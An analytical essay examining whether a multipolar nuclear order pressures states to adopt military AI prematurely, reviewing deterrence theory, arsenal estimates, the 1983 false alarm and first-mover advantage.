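# Nuclear multipolarity and the pressure to adopt military AI first

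## Nuclear deterrence, military AI and the claim that links them

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A nuclear order is multipolar when three or more of these states must each take at least two others into account when planning their forces. All nine are also investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in 2025. Some analysts fear that a state with several nuclear rivals will field military AI before the technology is ready, because one of those rivals might field it sooner.

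The clearest published form of this claim comes from James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) described a broad consensus among nuclear experts and nuclear-armed states that nobody should delegate decisions on launching missiles to AI. He called this consensus fragile and, without predicting that it would fail, thought it uncertain whether it could withstand "mounting first-mover advantage temptations in a multipolar nuclear order". A first-mover advantage is the gain from developing or fielding a capability before rivals do. Johnson also named a second pressure on the consensus, the human tendency to rely on machines and credit them with human qualities. Only the competitive pressure links AI to multipolarity, because this tendency would exist however many nuclear rivals a state had.

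### How deterrence by retaliation works

A state that deters by retaliation threatens any attacker with unacceptable damage in return. The threat works only if the attacker believes that enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. A state with a hundred missiles in known, unprotected places may therefore deter less well than one with twenty on submarines that nobody can find. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage.

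Counterforce attacks threaten that capability by targeting an opponent's nuclear forces instead of its cities. The targets are mobile missile launchers, missile submarines, and the command posts and communication links that would relay an order to retaliate. An attacker can strike at least some of these with precise conventional missiles or cyberattacks instead of nuclear weapons.

First-strike stability is the condition in which no state feels pressed to attack first, even in a crisis. It is absent when two states can each destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first. Even if neither wants a war, each has to reckon in a crisis that it could lose its deterrent by waiting, and each knows that the other is making the same calculation. Much of the literature uses the broader term strategic stability, which for some authors also covers the absence of reasons to build more weapons.

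A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them while the enemy's are still in flight, a policy called launch on warning. This protects the threat of retaliation, but it makes the decision depend on sensors and leaves very little time to decide, only minutes according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch on warning and France does not, while China and India typically store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime, so any launch would take longer.

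The people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack, and decides on and orders nuclear use, make up its nuclear command and control. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists the five functions that American doctrine assigns to it:

- force management, which covers the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of the forces and weapons
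- planning for their use
- situation monitoring, the collection and assessment of information on forces, possible targets and world events
- decision-making, including the review and consultation that come before an order
- force direction, which means carrying out the order, or stopping it

Public debate about AI tends to focus on the last two. Situation monitoring uses far more information, much of it from intelligence systems that also serve ordinary military purposes.

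### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the incident in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The Soviet Union had a ring of ground radars that could give its leaders as much as 15 minutes' warning of incoming warheads. That year it had added satellites to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes, with infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American launch fields. Petrov's centre had to validate any satellite warning before forwarding it to the main early-warning command.

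The system reported one launch, then four more. The likely cause was sunlight. The satellite on duty, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were aligned, and high clouds above the base probably reflected enough light into the sensors to look like missile exhaust. Petrov took no action. He reasoned that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also doubted the satellite technology, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

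It is harder than popular accounts suggest to establish how close the alarm came to causing a launch. Forden and colleagues found it unclear who held launch authority at the time, and they considered it possible that the alerts had gone automatically to the Soviet General Staff, so Petrov may not have been the only barrier to a launch.

The episode involved no machine learning, but it exposed the problem now at issue in the debate about AI. A sensor system gave a clear but wrong answer under conditions its designers had not foreseen, and the officer who doubted it relied on a belief about how wars begin that had not come from any sensor. Forden and colleagues add that the hardware was flawed and that the Soviet authorities had rushed it into service, which later investigators preferred not to admit. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to view the American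 missile fields from a different angle, so that one reflection could no longer blind the whole system.

### What armed forces use machine learning for

Machine-learning software derives its rules from patterns in data, while conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Five military uses of machine learning matter for nuclear deterrence.

Early warning is closest to Petrov's task. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes software that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce the number of false missile tracks for the US Space Force. It estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or pick out unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon's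 Defense Innovation Unit was seeking bids for more ambitious software, which would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Alerts, each with a confidence score, could go to a human analyst or straight into an automated process. The request for bids is evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but little evidence of what it already has. Greater speed would also not remove a limit Agahi identifies, which is that software able to recognise a launch may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a genuine threat.

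In surveillance, Johnson expects learning algorithms to let drones patrol large or dangerous areas and report suspicious activity as it happens, such as a military drill or the movement of mobile missile launchers. The algorithms can also search large amounts of intelligence for correlations, even when some of it is contradictory or an opponent has manipulated it. He thinks commanders who know more may have more time to make an informed decision, and may also be able to pre-empt an opponent's preparations for a nuclear strike.

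Decision-support systems process information once it arrives. SIPRI divides them by function into descriptive systems, which organise data into a picture of the situation; predictive systems, which estimate what will happen next; and prescriptive systems, which recommend a course of action. Prediction works best where physics governs the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile. It works much less well for an opponent's intentions or resolve, which are usually what a leader most needs to know in a nuclear crisis. Even a purely descriptive system can push its user towards an alarming conclusion by the way it arranges the facts. Automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output too much, adds to the risk, especially when there is no time to check that output.

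Autonomous vehicles and missiles can steer themselves and keep operating when an opponent jams their link to a human operator. Johnson mentions aerial drones, underwater vehicles, swarms, and manoeuvrable missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Some of these could carry nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Others could help hunt an opponent's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Autonomy could weaken or strengthen deterrence, since a vehicle that can operate for longer and needs no vulnerable data link might also improve its owner's second-strike capability.

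In cyber operations, too, machine learning can help both defenders and attackers. It can help protect nuclear systems by detecting unusual network behaviour and identifying malware. Attackers can use it to find software flaws that the defender has not discovered, or to generate realistic false data that mislead an opponent's recognition systems.

### Why AI outside nuclear command and control can still affect it

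Most of this activity takes place outside nuclear command and control. Johnson himself thought AI unlikely to have a material impact there, because today's algorithms are too unpredictable, opaque and easy to attack for unsupervised use where safety is critical. In September 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's more recent *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) says that AI is beginning to enter parts of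 the nuclear enterprise, with uses in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. These findings differ partly because the Initiative includes uses that inform the launch decision without replacing the person who makes it.

A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons relies on assessments prepared by other people and systems, and Shanahan warns that the leader may not know that AI shaped them. An error in an ordinary intelligence report can also affect military operations. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* summarises an account of a 2026 incident that CNN attributed to anonymous sources. According to those sources, an American analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese freighter's cargo and was told, falsely, that it included nuclear weapons components. The analyst put this into a formal report, and US forces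 had aircraft in the air before officials traced the mistake and stopped the operation. No nuclear command system was involved, yet the error nearly led one nuclear-armed state's forces to board another's merchant ship.

Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system fires missiles with either kind of warhead. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of force. The attacker may be targeting only the conventional forces, while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

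Speed also links military AI to nuclear deterrence. If AI accelerates conventional fighting, leaders have less time to interpret events. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means once events move so fast that people must rely on AI to keep up. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly endorsed, in some form, a rule that reserves the launch decision to a human, but such a rule does not settle that question.

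### The claim in five premises

Johnson's sentence does not explain how having several nuclear rivals leads to weaker limits on AI. The reconstruction below draws on his article and on his book *AI and the Bomb*, as reviewed in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), but Johnson does not present the argument in this form.

1. **Several nuclear rivals make each state less sure of its deterrent.** The comparison is with a state that faces a single rival. Johnson refers to a multipolar order without explaining why the number should matter, so this premise supplies a reason that his sentence leaves open.
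2. **Fielding military AI early brings a lasting gain.** In the book, Johnson describes an "AI security dilemma", a version of the older problem that steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Breakthroughs in AI could come extraordinarily fast, which gives states a reason to move first so as not to be second.
3. **Less secure states accept less tested AI to get that gain.** Johnson's fictional "flash war" between China and the United States has both governments fielding decision-support systems in haste, the American one with its tests unfinished.
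4. **Rivals answer in kind.** One state's early deployment gives the others a reason to hurry too, and their haste in turn seems to justify the first state's.
5. **Limits on AI in nuclear decisions therefore weaken.** This is the conclusion that Johnson's doubt points to. Restraint looks more expensive to each state as the others advance.

Premises 1 and 3 connect the argument to multipolarity. Without them, there could still be a hasty competition in military AI, for commercial reasons or because of rivalry between two large powers, but the number of nuclear-armed states would not explain it. Premise 2 can be read as a weaker claim, because a government will feel tempted as long as it believes in a lasting gain, even if there is none.

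The largest gap in the argument is between premise 4 and premise 5. Premises 2 to 4 concern military AI of every kind, most of which has little to do with launch orders, whereas the consensus that Johnson described covers a narrow set of decisions. Armed forces could race to deploy drones and targeting software while still keeping AI out of launch decisions. Premise 5 follows only if the pressure to adopt AI extends to those decisions, either through a deliberate change of policy or because leaders come to depend on AI assessments while formally keeping the decision for themselves.

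## What a multipolar nuclear order is and how it changes deterrence

Premise 1 is that a state with several nuclear rivals is less sure of its deterrent than a state with one. Arguments for it often fail to distinguish three things that can change separately: how many states have nuclear weapons, how many have large arsenals, and which states plan their forces against which. Although more than two states have had nuclear weapons since Britain's first test in 1952, most accounts treat the Cold War order as bipolar. As Andrew Krepinevich of the Hudson Institute pointed out in 2022, the Soviet Union and the United States each built more than 20,000 weapons and could largely discount arsenals in the low hundreds.

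### Nine arsenals, two of them very large

*World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), gives the newest estimates for all nine states, as of January 2026. In the table, the stockpile is the number of warheads available for use. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last column also counts retired warheads that await dismantling.

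| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Change in stockpile since January 2025 | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | +91 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 0 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | +20 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 0 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | +10 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
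| North Korea | 0 | 60 | +10 | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 9,745 | +131 | 12,187 |

These numbers are approximate. The head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 in March 2026, and part of the Russian increase in the table reflects new information about older weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give the same worldwide stockpile and total as the table in their count for the Federation of American Scientists, but this agreement adds little confidence because two researchers work on both counts.

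Whether there are two large nuclear powers or three depends on whether one counts warheads or launchers. By January 2026 China probably had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but it remains far behind both in warheads. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even a Chinese stockpile of more than 1,000 warheads in 2030 would equal only about a quarter of the present Russian or American one. Some of the smaller arsenals are also set to grow. President Macron said in March 2026 that he had ordered more French warheads, and Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260.

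### The end of New START

The New START treaty capped the long-range forces of the two largest nuclear powers until February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty took effect in 2011, and the two sides extended it by five years in 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

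In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year after it expired if the United States did the same. Washington never formally answered, and President Trump rejected the idea, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russian officials then said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. The limits now rest on an unverified promise that either side can drop at any time. Analysts also no longer get the figures that the two governments used to declare under the treaty.

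The American explanation bears directly on premise 1 because the government gave the number of its rivals as a reason for refusing limits, although this public justification may not be its real motive. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that the United States faced several nuclear powers and that a treaty with only one of them was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. He also suggested that the United States might now enlarge its arsenal, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

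### Who plans against whom

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, most of which hardly matter for nuclear planning. France and India, for example, have no dispute that would lead either to threaten the other. The pairs that matter often link into chains. The United States plans against Russia, China and North Korea. China has to consider the United States and India, and India has to consider China and Pakistan. Kristensen and Korda write that India's newer long-range weapons appear to be meant for use against China, although the rivalry with Pakistan still heavily influences India's planning.

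In a chain of nuclear rivals, one state's decision can affect another that nobody had in mind. If China builds more missiles because it fears an American attack, India sees a larger Chinese force, and the weapons India builds in response can also reach Pakistan. Krepinevich expects that China's expansion may set off this sequence. In the latest year, India added about ten warheads and Pakistan added none, which only faintly supports his expectation. How far arsenals have grown in response to one another is a question for the arms-race models.

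Russia's position is less obvious. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that when Putin suspended New START, he demanded that Britain and France join any future talks, so he evidently counts their weapons as well as America's. Britain and France gave him another reason to count them together in July 2025, when they declared that their independent nuclear forces "can be coordinated". By this count, the United States, Russia, China and India each have at least two nuclear-armed states to take into account, so the present order is multipolar. Pakistan, North Korea, Britain and France each plan mainly against one nuclear-armed state, and Israel's main enemies have no nuclear weapons.

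Such a pattern can exist long before the arsenals are similar in size. Litwak (2023), in *Tripolar Instability*, recalls that President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972 partly to outflank the Soviet Union. China then had two nuclear-armed opponents and a very small force. Its force has since become large enough to affect how many weapons the other two think they need.

### Why three states cannot each match the other two

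Krepinevich's best-known argument is that parity, meaning arsenals of similar size, is out of reach when three rivals each try to match the other two combined. Moscow and Washington had treated parity as a basis for stable deterrence since their first talks on limiting strategic arms in 1969. Suppose that China, Russia and the United States each deploy 1,550 weapons. American planners might reasonably want another 1,550 to match their two rivals combined. Russian planners would probably want the same, and China would not want to lose its new parity. Each increase would raise the number that the others need.

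He makes the point with an example, but it also has a short general proof. Let the three arsenals be *a*, *b* and *c*. If each has to be at least as large as the other two together, then:

- *a* ≥ *b* + *c*
- *b* ≥ *a* + *c*
- *c* ≥ *a* + *b*

Adding the three lines gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), which is true only if the total is zero or less. No arsenal can be negative, so all three must be zero. Two states cannot both meet the standard while the third is armed, because adding the first two lines gives 0 ≥ 2*c*. With only two states, the conditions are *a* ≥ *b* and *b* ≥ *a*, which equal arsenals satisfy.

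A race for this kind of parity would accelerate. If the three states started at 1,550 warheads each and took turns matching the combined total of the other two, the first would build up to 3,100, the second to 4,650 and the third to 7,750. The first would then need 12,400.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to combined parity, where each state matches the total of its rivals' arsenals. Ordinary parity, where each state matches each rival individually, is possible among any number of states. Three states with arsenals of 1,550 each have it, for example. A government has reason to want combined parity only if it believes that having fewer weapons than its rivals combined would put it at a disadvantage, and it expects them to act together or one to exploit a war with the other.

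### Enough survivors instead of equal numbers

Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter, who work on nuclear policy in the United States, argued in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article that the existing American arsenal can deter both China and Russia, because deterrence requires enough surviving weapons to retaliate rather than parity.

Let *R* be the number of surviving warheads a state needs to do unacceptable damage to one rival. The state needs a separate *R* for each rival, because if it spent its only reserve on one attacker, it would have nothing left to deter the next. If *n* nuclear-armed states are all rivals of one another, each therefore needs (*n* − 1)*R* surviving warheads. With *R* at 100, a state with one rival needs 100, a state with two needs 200, and a state that had to deter all eight other nuclear-armed states would need 800. The requirement rises by *R* with each new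 rival, and a state that has met it can stop building.

Krepinevich's other main example uses the same reasoning with a larger *R*. In 1964 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. To deter both Russia and China by this standard, the United States would need 800 surviving weapons. Krepinevich infers that it would arguably need an arsenal twice as large, 3,100 weapons instead of 1,550.

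The doubling assumes that China and Russia attack together, but in his example only China attacks. Suppose that a surprise attack by 1,550 Chinese warheads would destroy 1,150 of 1,550 American ones and leave 400. For 800 to survive the same attack, the United States would need 1,950 warheads, provided that it placed the extra 400 where they added to China's targets. It would need 3,100 if China and Russia attacked together and destroyed 2,300 between them.

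However, rivals may expand their own forces, and larger forces can destroy more. A small model shows when the sufficiency argument still holds. Suppose all states have arsenals of equal size, an attacker uses its whole arsenal, and each attacking warhead destroys *p* of the victim's warheads on average. The table gives the arsenal each state would need if *R* is 100.

| Warheads destroyed per attacking warhead (*p*) | Two states | Three states, one attacker | Three states, joint attack by two |
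|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 134 | 267 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 167 | 334 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 | no number is enough |

At a *p* of 0.5, two attackers together destroy the victim's entire arsenal, even if all three states add warheads at the same rate. Between two states, this happens only when *p* reaches 1. A third state therefore adds another *R* and, if a state's two rivals might attack together, also halves the vulnerability that state can tolerate before an equal buildup can no longer preserve its ability to retaliate.

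The value of *p* depends mostly on where the weapons are. It stays low for submarines at sea, however many warheads the attacker has, and is higher for missiles in silos. Silos became more vulnerable when missiles began to carry several warheads that can each hit a different target, because one missile could then destroy several others before launch. Krepinevich concedes that submarines might solve the problem, but notes that they eventually have to return to port.

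Sufficiency ends the race only among states that are content to be able to retaliate. Some planners also want to be capable of counterforce attacks, which target rivals' nuclear weapons, to limit the damage to their own country. If each rival weapon requires a separate warhead to destroy it, a state with this aim needs as many warheads as its rivals have combined. This is the parity condition again, and three states could not all meet it.

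### What a third party adds

These calculations depend heavily on the possibility of a joint attack, which for the large powers means an attack by Russia and China on the United States. The two declared in February 2022 that their partnership had "no limits", but Litwak describes a more cautious relationship since then. Early in the war in Ukraine, China gave Russia diplomatic and economic support but withheld arms sales and warned Putin against nuclear escalation. A joint nuclear attack looks remote on this evidence. It is more plausible that one of them would take advantage of a war between the United States and the other, perhaps by using conventional forces in its own region.

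A bystander of this kind can both discourage and encourage a first strike. It discourages one because an attack uses up weapons. If China fired 1,000 of its 1,550 warheads at the United States, it would have 550 left to face Russia's 1,550, however many American weapons it had destroyed. The bystander always gains on the attacker, which is a reason for caution that two lone rivals do not have. Krepinevich accepts this point but thinks it fails in the worst kind of crisis, when a leader has concluded that an attack is coming anyway. Waiting would then mean losing weapons to one rival and facing the other from a weaker position.

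Both effects are plausible, and nobody can measure which is stronger. But the caution depends on the attacker having to use up nuclear warheads. A state that could disable an opponent's missiles with conventional weapons or cyberattacks would keep its warheads for the third party and lose most of this reason for restraint.

Third parties also cause trouble in peacetime, because states cannot tell from a weapon alone whom it is aimed at. SIPRI reports that some Americans want to put more warheads on existing missiles in response to China's build-up. Russia would have to plan for those warheads too, whatever Washington said about their purpose. Two rivals can at least see that each is building against the other, but when there are three, a state may read a programme as hostile when it was a response to somebody else. The two states cannot easily negotiate a solution, because the cause lies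 with a third.

Promises to allies also become harder to believe. The United States has promised to defend countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Krepinevich argues that if it has to keep some forces in reserve for a second large opponent, these allies may doubt the promise and some may want nuclear weapons of their own, which would add more states to the nuclear order.

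Litwak describes the danger in the most general terms. He divides strategic stability into arms-race stability and crisis stability, and thinks the emerging three-power order undermines both. Much of his case, however, would also apply to a planner who faced only one rival. He points to the collapse of arms control, new technologies, the blurring of conventional and nuclear operations, and Russia and China contesting matters they regard as vital, in Ukraine and over Taiwan. He also notes that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which took place in a two-power order, nearly ended in nuclear war. The stability he says the present order is losing came later, once both sides had forces that could survive an attack and had begun to sign agreements.

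### Catalytic war and AI

A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two others. The idea dates from the Cold War, when strategists worried that a smaller state might set off a nuclear exchange between the superpowers, for example by an anonymous attack that the victim would blame on its main rival. Johnson revived it in *AI and the Bomb*, where he argues that AI makes this easier. A third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon, or even a state's backing. It might forge a recording of a leader, corrupt the data that an opponent's warning systems rely on, or spread false reports during a crisis, when officials have little time to check them.

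AI has made forgery easier, but it is less clear that forgery could start a nuclear war. According to Kristensen and Korda, Russia and the United States require two independent methods of detecting a launch before they authorise retaliation, and China appears to be developing a similar arrangement. A forger would therefore have to fool infrared satellites and ground radars at the same time, with a fake attack large enough to be believable. The 1983 false alarm appeared on satellites but not on ground radars, and it showed too few missiles to be believable.

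Provoking a smaller clash would be much easier. The chatbot error about the Chinese freighter nearly provoked one in 2026, although nobody intended to deceive anyone. The incident supports a modest version of Johnson's argument, that false information can bring two nuclear-armed states closer to a conventional confrontation that could later escalate. A deceiver could also more plausibly worsen an existing crisis than start a war from nothing, because a government at peace has time and reason to doubt what it is told.

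Two changes may be reducing the time officials have to discover a deception. Kristensen and Korda think China and India may each have begun to deploy a small number of warheads instead of keeping them all in storage. The US Defense Department believes China is also moving towards launch on warning.

The argument has a weakness as support for premise 1, though. If the provoker needs no nuclear weapons, catalytic war could happen with only two nuclear-armed states. Additional nuclear powers make it somewhat more likely because they create more pairs that somebody could set against each other and make blame harder to assign. If an unidentified submarine fired a missile, a state with one nuclear rival would have only one suspect, while a state with more rivals would have several. That uncertainty might lead a government to delay retaliating until it knew who was responsible, or to retaliate against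 the wrong country.

### Waltz, Sagan and the argument for more nuclear states

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, thought that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more peaceful. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes his view that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero". A leader can hope to win a conventional war with acceptable losses, but attacking a nuclear-armed state risks the loss of cities whatever happens on the battlefield. Waltz thought this risk was so obvious that even rash governments would be careful.

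In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that a world of two great powers is more stable than a world of several, partly because states in a larger group more easily misjudge the strength of coalitions. Nuclear weapons ease that difficulty, because a government only has to work out whether a few warheads would get through, not which alliance would win a long war. Waltz spoke of "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". His reasoning matches the sufficiency reply to Krepinevich and also requires that some of the weapons would survive an attack.

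Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, answered Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which the two wrote as a debate. He objected that organisations, mostly military ones, manage nuclear weapons and do not behave like Waltz's careful leader. Officers may favour preventive war while a rival is still weak. They may neglect measures that would protect the weapons from attack, because these are expensive or conflict with established routines. Complicated systems also have accidents that nobody foresaw. New nuclear states may be especially prone to these failures if their civilian governments have little control over the armed forces.

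Both sides of this debate can cite the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, their most serious in decades. Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Kristensen and Korda report that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, which is the caution Waltz predicted. But nuclear weapons had not prevented the conflict, and a nervous commander could misread a strike on a base with a nuclear role. One conflict that stayed limited is not enough to estimate how likely the next one is to stay limited.

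Waltz's calculations are easy only if both sides understand deterrence in the same way, and Zatsepina argues that Russia and the West do not. In Russian doctrine, deterrence is a continuous activity that combines military and non-military pressure in both peace and war, so a move that one side intends as a warning may look to the other like the start of an attack. Her evidence comes from doctrine and official statements, which are a better guide to how officers talk than to what they would do. But if she is right, each additional nuclear power with its own understanding of deterrence makes misunderstanding more likely.

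Sagan's and Waltz's arguments have different implications for premise 1. Sagan's argument is about the number of nuclear-armed states. The causes of accidents he describes operate inside each state, so nine nuclear organisations will have more accidents than two, even if none has more than one enemy. Waltz's argument, if it is right, implies that a state with well-protected weapons has little to fear from a second or third rival.

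### Where premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is too strong as a general rule. A new rival raises the number of surviving weapons a state needs, but a state with a large, well-hidden arsenal can easily meet the higher requirement. A new rival makes a state much less secure when its arsenal is small, when its weapons are easy to find, or when its rivals might attack together.

India fits the premise best. If *R*, the number of warheads that must survive an attack to deter one rival, is 100, then deterring Pakistan alone would require 53 per cent of India's 190 warheads to survive. Deterring China as well would require 200 surviving warheads, more than India has. An Indian government may accept a much smaller *R*, since almost any opponent would find the loss of a few large cities unacceptable. Whatever figure it chooses, adding a second rival roughly doubles the number of warheads that must survive,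 and the forces India builds to deter China make Pakistan less secure.

For China the same calculation gives 16 per cent of the stockpile against the United States alone and 32 per cent with India included. But India is probably not the main reason for China's doubts, because the submarines, silos and early-warning satellites China is acquiring would be just as useful against the United States if India had no nuclear weapons.

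The United States has the most warheads to spare in relation to its rivals, and in its case the premise describes official thinking better than it describes the number of warheads needed for retaliation. Even by McNamara's standard, the United States would need 800 warheads to survive an attack, which is 22 per cent of its stockpile. The pressure that American planners describe makes more sense if they want to be able to destroy Russian and Chinese forces, or fear a joint attack. Russia nominally faces three nuclear opponents, but they are allies of one another, and Britain and France together add only 515 warheads to America's 3,700, so Russia's position is closer to that of a state with one large rival.

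The number of rivals a state faces only partly explains how sure it is of its deterrent. Pakistan and North Korea may well be less sure of theirs than any of the large powers, but multipolarity is not the cause. Each plans mainly against a single nuclear-armed state that is far stronger in conventional forces, and North Korea's 60 warheads would fall short of an *R* of 100 even if all of them survived.

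## What first-mover advantage means and when it lasts

Premise 2 is that fielding military AI early brings a lasting gain. Writers use "first-mover advantage" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

- *Inventing first.* The state whose scientists or companies make a breakthrough gains military power from it. The evidence lies in comparing who invented past weapons with who later fought best with them.
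- *Fielding first.* The state that first has a weapon in service stays ahead for some time. Testing this means finding out how long rivals took to field something comparable, and at what cost.
- *Using a new weapon first.* The state that first fights with a weapon profits because its opponent has no defence yet. What matters here is how the fighting went and how soon the opponent found a counter.
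- *Winning outright.* The leader gets so far ahead that it can stop everyone else from catching up. The closest thing to a test is a period in which one state alone had a very powerful weapon.

First-strike advantage, the gain from attacking before the opponent does, is different from first-mover advantage. Two states with identical thirty-year-old missiles in silos can each have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis, although neither leads in technology. The first state to build very quiet missile submarines has a technological lead but less reason to attack, because its weapons would survive an enemy strike. People most easily confuse striking first with being the first to use a new weapon. The United States was the first to use nuclear weapons, in August 1945, but it used them against Japan, which had attacked it in December 1941.

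### What decides the length of a lead

Suppose a state makes a breakthrough and then needs a time *A* to bring it into effective military use. A rival needs a time *S* to find out what there is to copy, *C* to copy it, and *B* to bring the copy into use. The leader is then ahead for

*S* + *C* + *B* − *A*

Secrecy lengthens *S*, while cost and complexity lengthen *C*. If both armed forces adopt the technology equally fast, *A* and *B* cancel out and the lead is simply *S* + *C*. But a rival that adopts much faster can overtake the inventor. For example, if the secret holds for a year and the weapon takes two years to copy, an inventor that needs eight years to learn how to use it will fall a year behind a rival that needs four.

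Learning through use can help either side. The leader keeps improving its weapon, so the rival may finish copying a version that is already out of date. But the rival can also watch the leader's failures and avoid them, which shortens *B*.

The best-known account of *A* and *B* is the adoption-capacity theory of the political scientist Michael Horowitz. He set it out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) and adapted it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). In this theory, how quickly an innovation spreads and who benefits depend on how much money it takes to adopt and how far the armed forces must change. The money needed depends mainly on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market. An innovation is hard for the armed forces to adopt if it disrupts what they regard as their main task or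 threatens the standing of a powerful group, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

An expensive innovation that fits existing military routines favours states that are already rich and powerful. A cheap innovation that disrupts those routines favours younger or more open-minded forces, and the leading military power may be slow to see its value. If an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few states can follow, and those that master it can stay ahead for a long time.

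Horowitz's historical examples mostly concern organisation. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won because it understood better how to fight with them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concluded that leadership in technology is "less than half the battle" for military power.

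The theory explains the past more easily than it predicts the future. Horowitz concedes that arguments based on an organisation's culture can become circular, since it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried. The same problem makes it hard to forecast which armed forces will use AI well.

### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, focus on the copying time, *C*. They argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that the added difficulty outweighs any help imitators get from trade and better communications. Scholars had often assumed instead that rising powers can catch up cheaply by imitating the leader, and that globalisation and computer espionage now make this easier still. Gilli and Gilli compare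 Imperial Germany's response to the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Germany built a comparable ship, while China was still struggling when they wrote.

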